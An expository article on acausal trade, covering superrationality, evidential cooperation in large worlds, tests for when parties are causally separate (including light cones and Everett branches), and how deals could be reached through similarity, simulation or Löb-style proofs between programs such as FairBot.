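# Acausal trade: how it differs from causal cooperation, and whether resources or only behaviour can be traded

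## What acausal trade is

Acausal trade is a proposed kind of deal between parties who can neither contact nor affect each other. Each party does something the other wants, because its own choice depends on what the other would choose. Neither ever observes whether the other kept its side. The idea comes from a long dispute in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, over whether an agent should weigh only what its choice causes or also what its choice reveals about the rest of the world.

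Acausal trade relies on acausal dependence, a connection between two choices in which neither causes the other. The standard example is two copies of one program, which return the same output when given the same input, although neither acts on the other. Most writing on acausal trade is informal, and authors do not all use the term in the same way, so it helps to begin with the puzzle that led to the idea.

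### The prisoner's dilemma and the copy

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) gives an example with dollar payoffs in *Metamagical Themas*. If both cooperate, each gets $3. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defection is the dominant choice, meaning that it pays more whatever the other player does. A defector gets $5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get $1 each, though they would have got $3 each by cooperating. In a repeated game, each player could reward or punish the other's earlier moves, but this is impossible in a single round.

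Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends for a column in *Scientific American* in June 1983. Each sent him one letter, C or D, as their move against all nineteen others. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19, while a lone defector would have taken $95. He expected most of them to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, which at his payoffs means $43 for each defector and $15 for each cooperator. Some of the cooperators had personal motives; one did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal. Perhaps the most instructive reply came from Scott Buresh, who assumed that everybody was going through the same mental process as he was. He leaned towards cooperation about a third of the time, so he predicted that about a third of the players would cooperate, and then he defected. He used his likeness to the others to predict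 their choices, but treated the prediction as though his own decision had no bearing on it.

Hofstadter thought that this last step was the mistake. If reasoning alone settles what to do, then everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The mixed outcomes therefore drop out. What remains is a choice between a world in which all rational players cooperate and a world in which all of them defect, and every player does better in the world of cooperators. He called this way of choosing superrationality: a superrational player chooses on the assumption that all equally rational players in the same position will choose alike. (The same column contains his Platonia dilemma, a puzzle about a prize that only one of twenty people can claim.)

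The argument's weak point is that it doesn't establish which choice rational players will share. A player already convinced that dominance reasoning is correct can agree that all rational players choose alike, and conclude that they all defect. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (August 2017), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld relies more on similarity between the players' ways of deciding, which he considers the more rigorous basis.

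Similarity is strongest when the two players are exact copies in identical surroundings and decide deterministically. One then cannot cooperate while the other defects. Defection is still dominant in the payoff table, since it gives a higher payoff for any fixed choice by the copy, but two of the table's four cells can never occur. If the players differ only slightly, such as by reading the rules in different typefaces, they will still almost certainly decide alike. The correlation weakens as the differences begin to affect the reasoning itself, and for two ordinary people it may be slight. Oesterheld says that even if he received such a letter, he would not treat his decision as fixing the others' with near certainty.

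### What the decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory, an agent ranks acts by their effects. The player's choice has no effect on the copy's, so she treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects. A defender of the theory can accept that the copy will choose as she does and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate. On this view, a player who cooperated and collected $3 could have had $5 by defecting, because her copy would have cooperated anyway. No experiment can refute this, because the disagreement is about what would have happened if she had chosen differently. The position has wide support among philosophers. Oesterheld cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers on Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already filled or not filled a box according to its forecast of the player's choice. About 30% of respondents gave the causal answer and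 about 20% the opposing one. A causal decision theorist does have one way to cooperate with copies. If she learns today that someone will copy her tonight, she can commit herself now, because doing so will affect what tomorrow's copies do. This works only for copies made from her future self, so it doesn't help two parties who came about independently in distant places.

Under evidential decision theory an agent ranks acts by how well things are likely to go, given that she performs them. If she cooperates, she can be sure that her copy does too, so she cooperates. The theory also gives a graded verdict when the likeness is imperfect. Let each player choose between giving the other a benefit *b*(other) and keeping a smaller benefit *b*(own). Oesterheld derives that she should cooperate when

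*b*(other) × [P(C | C) − P(C | D)] > *b*(own),

where P(C | C) is the probability that the other cooperates given that she does, and P(C | D) the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. Against an exact copy the bracket equals 1, and any gift worth more to the recipient than to the giver is worth making. If each player is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, the bracket is 0.6, and the gift must be worth more than about 1.67 times what the giver forgoes. Critics reply that this confuses signs with effects. If some bodily condition caused both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself did no harm, an evidential agent would seem bound to give up smoking merely to avoid bad news about her health. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a 2024 collection of answers to common objections, gives the usual defence: the agent already notices her desire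 to smoke, and once she has noticed it, the act of smoking tells her nothing further about the condition.

A third family of theories includes functional and updateless decision theory. Under functional decision theory, an agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure returned one answer rather than another. Her copy runs the same procedure, so its answer varies with hers, and she cooperates. This connection is logical, whereas evidential decision theory requires only a probabilistic one. How far it extends is unclear, because functional decision theory still lacks a formal statement that covers near-copies. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before she learned the particulars of her situation. She also cooperates with an exact copy, and being updateless changes her choice only when she receives new information. Oesterheld imagines a postal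 worker with an excellent forecasting record who tells a player, as she hands in her decision to cooperate, that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Her choice now reveals almost nothing about theirs, so an ordinary evidential agent switches to defecting. All the others heard a similar forecast and switched for the same reason. An updateless agent still cooperates, because a group that cooperates whatever it hears does better than a group that acts on the forecasts.

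Superrational cooperation works under most non-causal decision theories, so one can accept it without deciding which of them is correct. But one must accept that some non-causal reasons for cooperating are good ones. A strict causal decision theorist would find little to discuss in acausal trade, apart from special cases such as advance commitment.

### From superrationality to trade between strangers

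Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality", but Oesterheld finds the basic argument in earlier work by Davis (1977) and Horgan (1981). He thinks the fullest treatment before his own is in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Drescher called the mechanism subjunctive reciprocity and used it to justify behaviour that looks altruistic. He also recognised that an agent can help one person and expect help from another. However, Drescher was concerned with agents on Earth, and his argument still required them to be alike.

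Acausal trade relies on prediction and does not require the agents to be alike. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade*, a reference entry on a discussion site where much of this literature appeared, defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it. The agents may have different designs and aims. They may also lack any direct evidence that the other exists, in which case each has to estimate how probable such a partner is and weight its efforts accordingly. One agent might know the other's source code, simulate it, or work out from general principles what a capable agent with certain aims would do. An agent that resembles its partner can also use its own thinking as a rough simulation of the partner's. The trade fails if either agent is not capable enough to predict the other or has nothing to offer that the other would value.

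Oesterheld returned to similarity between agents, but applied it across a universe or multiverse. He argued that it probably contains a vast number of agents beyond our causal reach, and that some of them reason about decisions much as people here do but want different things. In his example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It can add 1 unit to its own aims, or 100 units to the aims of distant agents who care about art, science and flourishing societies. Elsewhere, an agent who values art and interesting events lives in a world full of them but also full of neglected suffering, which it could easily relieve. Neither can affect the other's world. But if the two think alike, each has reason to expect that if it helps the other's aims, the other will do the same. Both then do better by their own aims, provided that each cares about what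 happens in places it will never see.

Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and it means cooperating with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence of theirs. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) recast it as a bargaining problem in which no party knows for certain what the others value or what situation they are in. The idea remains a minority interest. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, notes in its *Overview* of work on ECL that the topic is not among its current priorities.

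### Reciprocity and correlation

ECL is easy to confuse with the trade that LessWrong describes because both involve mutual benefit without contact, but they differ in what makes cooperation reasonable.

In reciprocal trade, one party does something for the other if the other does something in return. In the simplest form, each party cooperates if and only if the other does. This resembles the tit-for-tat strategy in repeated games, except that each party predicts the other's behaviour instead of observing it. Each party therefore needs a model of its particular partner, which can lead to circular reasoning, because A must predict B's choice in order to decide, and B's choice depends on what A will do. Oesterheld points to work by Barasz and colleagues (2014) showing that programs with access to each other's source code can sometimes avoid this circularity and cooperate. Because this modelling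 is so demanding, writers usually discuss reciprocal trade in connection with superintelligent AI systems.

ECL involves no condition and no model of a particular partner. An agent decides to help, and takes that decision as evidence that agents who reason similarly will also decide to help. In Oesterheld's donation ladder, players are placed in a long list without knowing their positions. Each can either give $5 to the next player down or keep $2, and they all decide in similar ways. Nobody can repay the player above, so the players can't sustain giving by returning favours, even if the game is repeated. But a player who gives has reason to think that the player above gave too, and so to expect $5 instead of the $2 she would otherwise have. Unless the players are updateless, this cooperation fails if they know their positions. The first player has nobody above her, so she keeps her money.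 The second foresees this and does the same, and so on down the list.

Reciprocal trade and ECL fail in different circumstances. Reciprocal trade fails when prediction is poor, or when the partner does not base its conduct on its predictions. ECL can survive weak correlation with any single agent, because many weak correlations may add up in a large enough world. It is more vulnerable to the correlations being with the wrong agents. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents correlate much more strongly with those who share their values than with others. If that is right, an agent who sacrifices its own aims to help agents with different values mostly learns that those who share its values are making the same sacrifice, and learns little about whether the agents it helps are helping in return.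 This seems to be the most serious doubt about ECL that does not depend on causal decision theory, and nobody has good measurements to settle it.

Whether ECL counts as acausal trade depends partly on how the term is used. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* answers "typically, no", because people usually use the term to mean the conditional, reciprocal kind. Oesterheld allows that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents' choices are correlated because the agents are alike, so they don't need to model each other. The broad definition at the start of this section covers both ECL and the reciprocal kind, since each party's choice depends on what the other would choose.

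### Two parties with a hundred units each

Suppose A and B live in separate regions, where a party's region is the part of the world it can causally affect. Each has 100 units of some resource. Each unit of the resource gives its owner 1 unit of utility if kept, or gives the other party 3 if spent on that party's aims. If each party either keeps everything or gives everything, the utilities are as follows, with A's first.

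| | B keeps | B gives |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 100, 100 | 400, 0 |
| **A gives** | 0, 400 | 300, 300 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A is 100 better off if it keeps its units, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two causal decision theorists would therefore keep their units and end with 100 each. If the two parties are certain to choose alike, and both count that as a reason to give, they will give their units to each other and end with 300 each.

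Between those extremes, Oesterheld's inequality gives the threshold for trade. The giver loses 100 and the other party gains 300, so an evidential agent gives if doing so raises the probability that the other gives by more than 100/300, or one third. If each party is 80% likely to do what the other does, A can expect 240 from giving and 160 from keeping. At 60%, the figures are 180 and 220, so no trade takes place. The calculation has the same form on the reciprocal route, but there the two choices are linked by B's forecast of A and B's policy of giving only to a party that would give.

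The gain comes from the factor of three, which reflects that one party may be able to serve the other's aims using few resources. With a factor of one, each party would end with 100 whether both gave or both kept.

When both parties give, no unit leaves the region it started in. A's hundred units stay where A can reach them, and B never holds or controls any of them. It is therefore disputed whether such a deal trades resources or only behaviour. One can describe it as a trade of resources, since each party has had 100 units of the other's stock spent on its own aims, or as a trade of behaviour that happens to use up those units. The literature leaves room for both descriptions. LessWrong defines the trade by what the agents do for each other, then illustrates it with agents for whom the scarce resource is time or space. The difference begins to matter when two parties have claims on the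 same stock, because a promise to act well in one's own region is then not an obvious substitute for getting the stock itself.

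## How to tell whether two parties are causally separate

Writers on acausal trade use "acausal" in two senses. In the weak sense, two parties' choices depend on each other without either choice causing the other, though the parties may interact later. The strong sense also requires the parties to be fully separate, meaning that nothing either does can ever physically affect the other or anything the other can reach.

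The dispute over whether resources can be traded depends on what a writer means by "causally separate". Parties who will meet after choosing can hand over resources or fight over them. Fully separate parties can do neither, so resources could only enter their deal in some other way.

### The next room and the next universe

Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, drew this distinction using a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. A copy in the next room will interact with the player after both have decided, but a copy in another universe never will. Armstrong had devised a simple way to break acausal trade that worked on copies in different universes but not on copies in adjoining rooms. He therefore proposed calling a trade "fully" acausal only when the two agents' futures never interact.

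Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the phenomenon is exactly the same in both cases and only the circumstances differ. He preferred to call the next-room case "pre-causal acausal trade", though he thought this a quibble about terms. Another commenter on *"Fully" acausal trade* argued instead that the next-room case mostly isn't acausal, because expected future dealings would dominate it.

Kokotajlo seems right about what links the choices, since two copies run the same program however far apart they are. The other commenter is right about many real cases, since people who expect to meet again have ordinary reasons to behave well. But if neither copy ever learns what the other chose, those reasons disappear and the acausal reason for cooperating remains. Armstrong's distinction still matters for whether resources can be traded, because a copy in the next room can carry them to the other copy.

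### Three tests

To find out how separate two parties are, one can ask three questions in order. "Affect" here means ordinary physical causation.

1. Can one party's choice affect the other party's choice?
2. Can one party's act change what the other physically has or can reach?
3. Will the effects of the two parties' acts ever meet?

If the answer to all three questions is no, the parties are fully separate, and any deal between them is acausal in the strong sense. If neither choice can affect the other, but the parties can reach each other or their effects will meet, a deal can be acausal only in the weak sense. If one choice does affect the other, the link between them is at least partly causal. Separation alone does not make a trade possible. Two strangers in universes that cannot reach each other are fully separate, but they have no deal if their choices are unrelated.

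The choice test concerns only the two decisions. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives an example in which two programs run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers, C or D, at the same time. Each is a FairBot, a program that cooperates once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate with it. Each finishes its proof before the other prints anything, so what one prints has no causal effect on what the other prints. Somebody must have given each program the other's code, but that happened earlier and is not an effect of either answer.

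Players can be separate by the choice test but not by the reach test, as they are in the standard games. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's letter, a player who sends C does not affect what the others decide, but she raises each of their payoffs by $2. The puzzle that led to the idea of acausal trade therefore includes an ordinary causal channel for delivering benefits, which distant agents who practise ECL do not have.

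The meeting test covers parties who can never reach each other but can both reach some third place. They might compete for what is there, so they are not fully separate.

All three questions apply in both directions. They also apply to acts at a particular time, because parties who cannot affect each other today may have had contact before.

### Five cases

| Case | Can one choice affect the other? | Can one party change what the other has or can reach? | Will their effects meet? | Sense in which a deal is acausal |
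|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy in the next room | No, if both choose before communicating | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| A copy in an unreachable universe | No | No | No | Strong |
| An ancestor and a descendant | Only the ancestor's can affect the descendant's | Only the ancestor can | Yes | Weak, and only where the ancestor acts on a forecast of the descendant |
| Two civilisations that will meet later | No, for choices made before contact | Yes, in time | Yes | Weak |
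| A simulator and the mind it simulates | Yes, usually in both directions | Yes | Yes | Neither, as a rule |

The ancestor and the descendant are causally separate in only one direction. A grandfather who saves for his granddaughter affects what she will have and may affect how she decides, but she cannot affect what he did. If he saved because he foresaw that she would use the money as he wished, his choice depended on hers without her causing it. That dependence makes this part of their dealings acausal in the weak sense, while the money is an ordinary bequest.

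Two civilisations that will eventually meet can be causally separate at first and lose that separation later. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* considers deals between an artificial superintelligence expanding from Earth and the civilisations that the paper assumes it will meet. Until light from one has reached the other, neither's choices can affect the other's. Once they meet, however, they may have rival claims to the same matter.

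A simulator controls the computer on which the simulated mind runs, so it can alter the mind's surroundings or switch it off. If the simulator reads the mind's answers and acts on them, the mind affects the simulator too. The case can look acausal because people easily confuse the simulated mind with a distant agent that it models. The simulator may be fully separate from that agent while having complete control over the model, so it can use the simulation to predict the agent without contact.

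### Light cones and distant regions

Only the copy in the unreachable universe is causally separate by all three tests. The strong sense of "acausal" therefore applies to real cases only if physics keeps some parties apart forever.

The best-supported candidate for a barrier that keeps two parties causally separate is the speed of light combined with the expansion of space. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places and times that its light could reach, which are called its future light cone. Its past light cone is everything that could have affected it. In a universe that did not expand, the speed limit would only delay contact, because the future light cones of any two events would eventually overlap. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains that because expansion is accelerating, light leaving Earth today will never get beyond the galaxies that are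 now about 16.5 billion light years away. The space in between grows too quickly. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe, which holds roughly 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those now observable.

If a civilisation is further off than that, nobody on Earth can now affect it where it is, and by symmetry nothing it does from now on can affect Earth. The two may still not be fully separate, because their affectable spheres overlap if they are less than 33.0 billion light years apart. At 25 billion light years, by simple geometry, the overlap is about 8% of each sphere, or about 1.6 billion galaxies on Ord's count. The two civilisations could have competing claims to those galaxies, although neither could ever get a signal to the other's home. Beyond 33.0 billion light years the spheres don't overlap, so there are no resources that both could use.

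These limits are for light, and ships are slower, so whether two expanding civilisations ever meet depends on how fast both travel as well as how far apart they start. If both expanded at a steady half of light speed, their ships could meet only if the civilisations were now within 16.5 billion light years of each other.

Whether one party can affect another also depends on when it acts. Light from a galaxy about 31 billion light years away can reach Earth if it set out in roughly the first 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang, but not if it sets out now. An early civilisation there could thus influence people on Earth who could never reply. Ord imagines astronomers detecting a civilisation with which they can never interact, and he thinks the sight would still transform human ambitions. In that case, the choice test gives a "yes" for the influence of the civilisation's early acts on Earth,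 even if nothing either party does from now on can reach the other.

This all assumes the standard cosmological model, in which a constant dark energy drives the universe's accelerating expansion. The evidence for the model is substantial but does not rule out every rival. The model sets *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, at exactly −1, and the estimates available to Ord put it within about 10% of that. Any value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave only a finite number of galaxies within reach. If *w* were above −1/3, light could pass an unlimited number of galaxies, and a civilisation would eventually meet others on all sides. No two regions of ordinary space would then stay causally separate forever, so strongly acausal trade between them would be impossible.

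We are also assuming that agents live in these distant regions. Cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue well beyond the observable part, but even travellers from Earth could never see anything more than about 79.4 billion light years away. Nobody can check whether agents exist out there, let alone whether they decide as people here do. The assumption does not require exotic physics, though. Treutlein counts any causally disconnected part of the whole as a "universe", and allows that these parts may just be far-apart regions of space.

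### Everett branches

Oesterheld's "multiverse" is broad enough to include Hugh Everett's 1957 many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this view, a quantum measurement divides the world into branches, one for each outcome, with a version of the observer in each. Once the observer has interacted with a complex environment, the branches evolve almost independently, a process called decoherence. The versions of a person in two newly divided branches are nearly exact copies, so their choices should be closely correlated.

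Separation by quantum branches is more speculative than separation by distance, because most physicists do not favour the many-worlds interpretation, which implies the branches. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* with more than 1,100 responses. Of the respondents, 15% favoured many worlds and 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, in which a measurement leaves a single definite result. Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct, rather than adequate or useful.

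Even if the branches exist, it may be possible in principle to connect them. *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches* (Violaris, 2026) offers a counterexample, within standard quantum theory, to the common view among physicists that communication between branches would violate the theory's linearity. Linearity means that each part of a superposition evolves as though the others were absent. In the thought experiment, an observer in an isolated laboratory measures a quantum bit and enters room 0 or room 1 according to the result, so there are now two versions of her. Each writes a message on paper.

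An outside experimenter then runs the laboratory's dynamics backwards, which removes every trace of the composing except the paper. This returns both versions to the moment they entered their rooms, and the experimenter knows exactly how they differ at that point. He swaps those differences, leaves the paper alone, and runs the dynamics forwards again. Each version now remembers composing her own message but finds the other's in front of her. The experimenter doesn't need to know either message. He has to swap the observers because, as Violaris proves, no fixed operation could swap the messages directly.

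The procedure requires running a person and her surroundings backwards exactly. Violaris thinks that today's quantum computers could probably simulate a simple version with six quantum bits, but nobody can do anything similar to a human being. It is also doubtful whether the messages change branches at all, since the exchange could equally be a way of turning each observer into the other. In practice, two ordinary branches are still separate by all three tests, because nobody has enough control to connect them. If the standard cosmology is right, no amount of control could connect two regions 40 billion light years apart.

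### Shared origins

Two branches can be causally separate after they divide even though they share a past. A common cause can make two things alike without letting either affect the other. If an engineer installs the same program on two probes and sends them in opposite directions, the probes will give the same answers to the same questions, but later damage to one won't affect the other.

The same holds for distant civilisations. Two that exist today, 50 billion light years apart, have no common future. But the past light cone of each includes matter up to 46.4 billion light years away, so some events soon after the Big Bang could have influenced both. Ord calls events completely causally separated only if they have neither a past nor a future in common. Strongly acausal trade requires only that neither party's acts from now on can affect the other or anything the other can reach. A common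 past may help by making the parties more likely to think alike.

Parties can also become causally separate after a long shared history. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut off Earth's small group of galaxies from all others, and will isolate other groups at around the same time. If one civilisation had settled many groups by then, its outposts in different groups would have the same ancestors, and perhaps the same programs, but could never affect each other again.

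*Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes agents who never interact but could each accept a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal decision theorist has no reason to accept the brand, but a common ancestor of all the agents would want them all to accept it. Although no such brand exists, agents who can commit themselves in advance could achieve the same result.

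The ancestor's influence here is causal, including through anything it gives out, such as fuel it divides between two expeditions before they leave. Only what the expeditions do for each other once they can no longer make contact could be acausal in the strong sense.

### Agents as algorithms

The tests treat the parties as physical things in particular places, but some defenders of acausal trade think this misidentifies them. LessWrong's entry leans towards this view when it contrasts causal decision theory, which treats the agent's algorithm as uncaused by the rest of the world, with updateless decision theory, which treats the algorithm as a cause that is itself determined by other factors, including the logical requirements of good choice. On the fuller version of this view, the trading partners are abstract algorithms, which, like the number seven, have no location. A person or a computer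 is an instance of such an algorithm and carries out its side of the deal by ordinary causal means, so on this view two instances of one algorithm share a single choice that takes effect in two places.

For exact copies, this changes how one should answer the choice test. There is only one choice, so it no longer makes sense to ask whether one choice affects the other. The verdict is the same, though, because the copies' agreement still doesn't result from a signal between them. The answers to the reach and meeting tests do not change, since whether someone can carry a box from one room to the next depends on the rooms. Only an algorithm's instances control fuel, land or galaxies, so any question about resources has to be about instances, and for them all five verdicts in the table stand.

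On this view, when we describe the simulator's case, we need to specify which instance of the agent is supposed to carry out the deal. If the simulated mind and a distant agent run the same algorithm, the simulator has complete power over one instance and is fully separate from the other. It could make a strongly acausal deal with the algorithm and rely on the distant instance to carry it out. The verdict in the table applies only to the instance on the simulator's own computer.

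This way of thinking also suits programs better than people. A deterministic program's code fixes its answer to every input. A human decision may depend partly on chance events in the brain, so it is unclear which algorithm a person is an instance of, or whether two people are ever instances of the same one. A defender can reply that only the piece of reasoning that settles the deal has to be the same in both parties, and that this piece might be much simpler than either of them.

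## How a deal can be struck without contact

Fully separate parties can make a deal only if similarity or prediction links their choices. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes these as the two acausal routes to cooperation. One party can predict the other by simulating it or by proving something about how it will act.

### Similarity

In the example of A and B, each has 100 units and must either keep or give all of them. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B's reasoning about the deal matches its own, in which case B will reach the same conclusion as A. If the reasoning doesn't match, B still has a 60% chance of giving, for reasons unrelated to A's.

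If A gives, the chance that B gives is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If A keeps, B gives only when the reasoning doesn't match, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The difference is 0.5, the chance of a match. B's unrelated generosity adds 0.3 to both figures, so it isn't a reason for A to give.

Similarity requires less knowledge than the other links, because A doesn't need a model of B in particular. According to LessWrong, people know that others exist with similar minds, goals and constraints, even without a specific partner in mind. The hard part is estimating the chance of a match, because two parties may agree on every step except the last, which decides whether they give. Hofstadter's twenty friends had a good deal in common but still split fourteen to six.

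Experiments on language models offer some evidence about what kind of similarity matters to agents that notice it. Za, Panos and Cuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in game-theoretic scenarios. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves, so correlation seems to have mattered more than identity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* finds that models differ drastically in how they respond to signals that another agent is similar to them. Neither result shows whether it is rational to cooperate on such grounds. According to a comment published alongside Chan's *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), a model that simply expects others to reason as it does may be exploited by models that don't. In A's terms, it would be putting the chance of a match at 50% when the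 true figure was much lower.

### Simulation

If A can run an accurate model of B, A can predict B's behaviour without any contact. But that alone doesn't produce a deal. If A predicts that B will give regardless of what A does, A gains most by giving nothing. A has a reason to give only if B's giving depends on A's, which requires B to predict A too.

Mutual simulation leads to a regress. The mathematician Andrew Critch, in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), describes the usual story, in which one civilisation simulates another that is simulating the first, and so on. If each waits to see what the other does before deciding, neither simulation ever finishes.

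Game theorists study a simpler version of the problem in which each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and returns a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

One can end the regress by adding a small chance of cooperating unconditionally. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that works as follows:

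1. With a small probability ε, give at once.
2. Otherwise, run the other player's program against this one and do whatever it does.

Suppose ε is 5% and A and B both submit this program. A's program has a 5% chance of giving immediately. Otherwise it runs B's program, which also has a 5% chance of giving immediately and otherwise runs A's program again. Eventually one of these nested runs gives immediately, and each run above it copies that answer. The chain is 20 runs long on average and has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 100. Since every chain ends in "give", both players give with certainty even though ε is small.

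Because the program has a small chance of giving unconditionally, it gives 5% of the time against a player who always keeps. It then averages 95 units of utility instead of 100, while the other player averages 115. The other player would get 300 by submitting the same program, so they have no reason to switch to always keeping. In this example, the pair of identical programs remains an equilibrium as long as ε is below two thirds.

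The method works only if the simulation behaves as the real party would. If B could tell it was running inside A's model, it might give in the simulation and keep in reality. Nobody knows how to simulate a distant civilisation faithfully even once, though running a short program twenty times is easy. Critch accepts that separate civilisations could have something to offer each other, but thinks simulation is an inefficient way for them to reach an agreement. He recommends arguments or formal proofs instead, because a finite argument can refer to itself without running itself.

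### Proof

The simplest program that uses the other player's source code cooperates if that code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies therefore cooperate, but one extra space in either program makes both defect. Critch (2016) notes that earlier cooperative equilibria, studied by Tennenholtz and by Fortnow, depended on this kind of test. A test based on proof is more robust because a program can prove how another will behave even if their code is very different.

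FairBot, the program that cooperates once it proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, seems to face the same regress as the simulators. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, removes this regress. The theorem is that any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" also proves φ (LaVictoire, 2014).

Let φ be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other. If φ were provable, each program could find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and φ would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Both programs can find that proof, so they cooperate. If its proof system is sound, FairBot finds no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, so it defects too.

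Löb's theorem is hard to prove, and its conclusion can look like a trick. James Payor found a related lemma that serves a similar purpose and has a simpler proof. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) interprets each line of that proof in terms of a group of people. Let *x* be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □*x* mean that there is a proof of *x*. The statement □*x* → *x* means that if there is a proof that the group will cooperate, it will. Critch calls a group trustworthy when this is true. This isn't guaranteed, since a group can misunderstand itself and a program that checks proofs can have bugs.

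The lemma is that if one can prove □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then one can prove *x*. In words, if the group provably cooperates whenever it can prove itself trustworthy, it provably cooperates. The proof has six lines:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If there is a proof that the group cooperates, there is a proof that it is trustworthy. This follows from line 1, because whatever provably follows from a provable statement is also provable.
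3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. If there is a proof that the group is trustworthy, it cooperates. This is the assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*. Line 2 leads from a proof of cooperation to a proof of trustworthiness, and line 3 leads from there to cooperation. The group is therefore trustworthy.
5. □(□*x* → *x*). Lines 1 to 4 are themselves a proof that the group is trustworthy, so such a proof exists.
6. *x*. By lines 3 and 5, the group cooperates.

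No step requires a member to simulate another member who is simulating the first. The important step is line 3, which states how the members decide. The lemma guarantees cooperation among members who decide that way, but it gives no reason to do so.

Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) applies the lemma to several agents with separate proof systems. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that a proof of universal cooperation, valid in every member's system, would lead everyone to cooperate. It follows that they all cooperate. The proof takes about six lines, compared with about 18 for a version that first proves Löb's theorem. In the running example, A would give if it could prove that a proof of "both give" would lead both to give, and B would follow the same rule.

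In the discussion that followed, Payor explained the idea as a way to avoid an infinite regress. Suppose Alice sees that Bob's decision depends on what he thinks she will do. She could think about Bob thinking about her thinking about Bob, and so on. Payor would rather she recognised that her own choice will determine what Bob finds when he thinks about her. She then tries to prove that Bob will cooperate if she provably cooperates, and she cooperates if she finds a proof. Another participant proved that an agent of this kind cooperates only with a partner who provably cooperates, so others can't exploit it.

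In the formal version, a conditional also counts as true when its first half is false, so if Alice could prove that her own cooperation was unprovable, the rule would tell her to cooperate anyway. She can never prove this, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that a statement is unprovable. Payor suspected that the construction might work only because two oddities cancel out, though he still trusted the underlying idea.

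□ covers proofs of any length, but real agents have limited time. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with bounded resources in a 2016 paper. For his own lemma, Payor sketched a program that looks for longer and longer proofs up to a limit. He claimed that two such programs cooperate if their limits are high enough and defect otherwise, but he didn't give a full proof.

In a review published with *Acausal normalcy*, the reviewer doubts that this kind of logic is the right model of acausal trade. One reason is that searching for proofs is intractable, since the number of candidate proofs grows too fast with their length. Another is that nobody knows how to extend the results naturally far beyond FairBots in a prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer still expects superrationality to have some mathematical justification, but of a different kind. The objection is strong, because a real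 deal would involve many possible actions, uncertain facts and a partner whose code nobody has supplied. *Payor's Lemma*, a LessWrong entry, reports that researchers hope to extend the lemma to probabilities, which would let agents cooperate when they are unsure of some facts.

Even with perfect knowledge of each other's code, the parties would still have to agree on a deal. A general theorem about program equilibrium shows that suitable programs can support any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets more than it could secure on its own. A and B can each secure 100 by keeping. So one possible equilibrium is that both give and get 300, but another is that A always gives while B gives half the time. A would then average 150 and B 350. Both do better than they would without a deal, so the mathematics of proof does not rule out the lopsided arrangement.

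### When giving pays

An evidential agent can apply the same one-third threshold as before, whichever link connects the parties. For each link, let *p* be the chance that B gives if A gives, and *q* the chance that B gives if A keeps.

If A gives, it gets 300 when B also gives and nothing when B keeps, so giving yields 300*p* on average. If A keeps, it gets 400 when B gives and 100 when B keeps. Keeping therefore yields 400*q* + 100(1 − *q*), which is 100 + 300*q*. Giving is better when

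300*p* > 100 + 300*q*, or *p* − *q* > 1/3.

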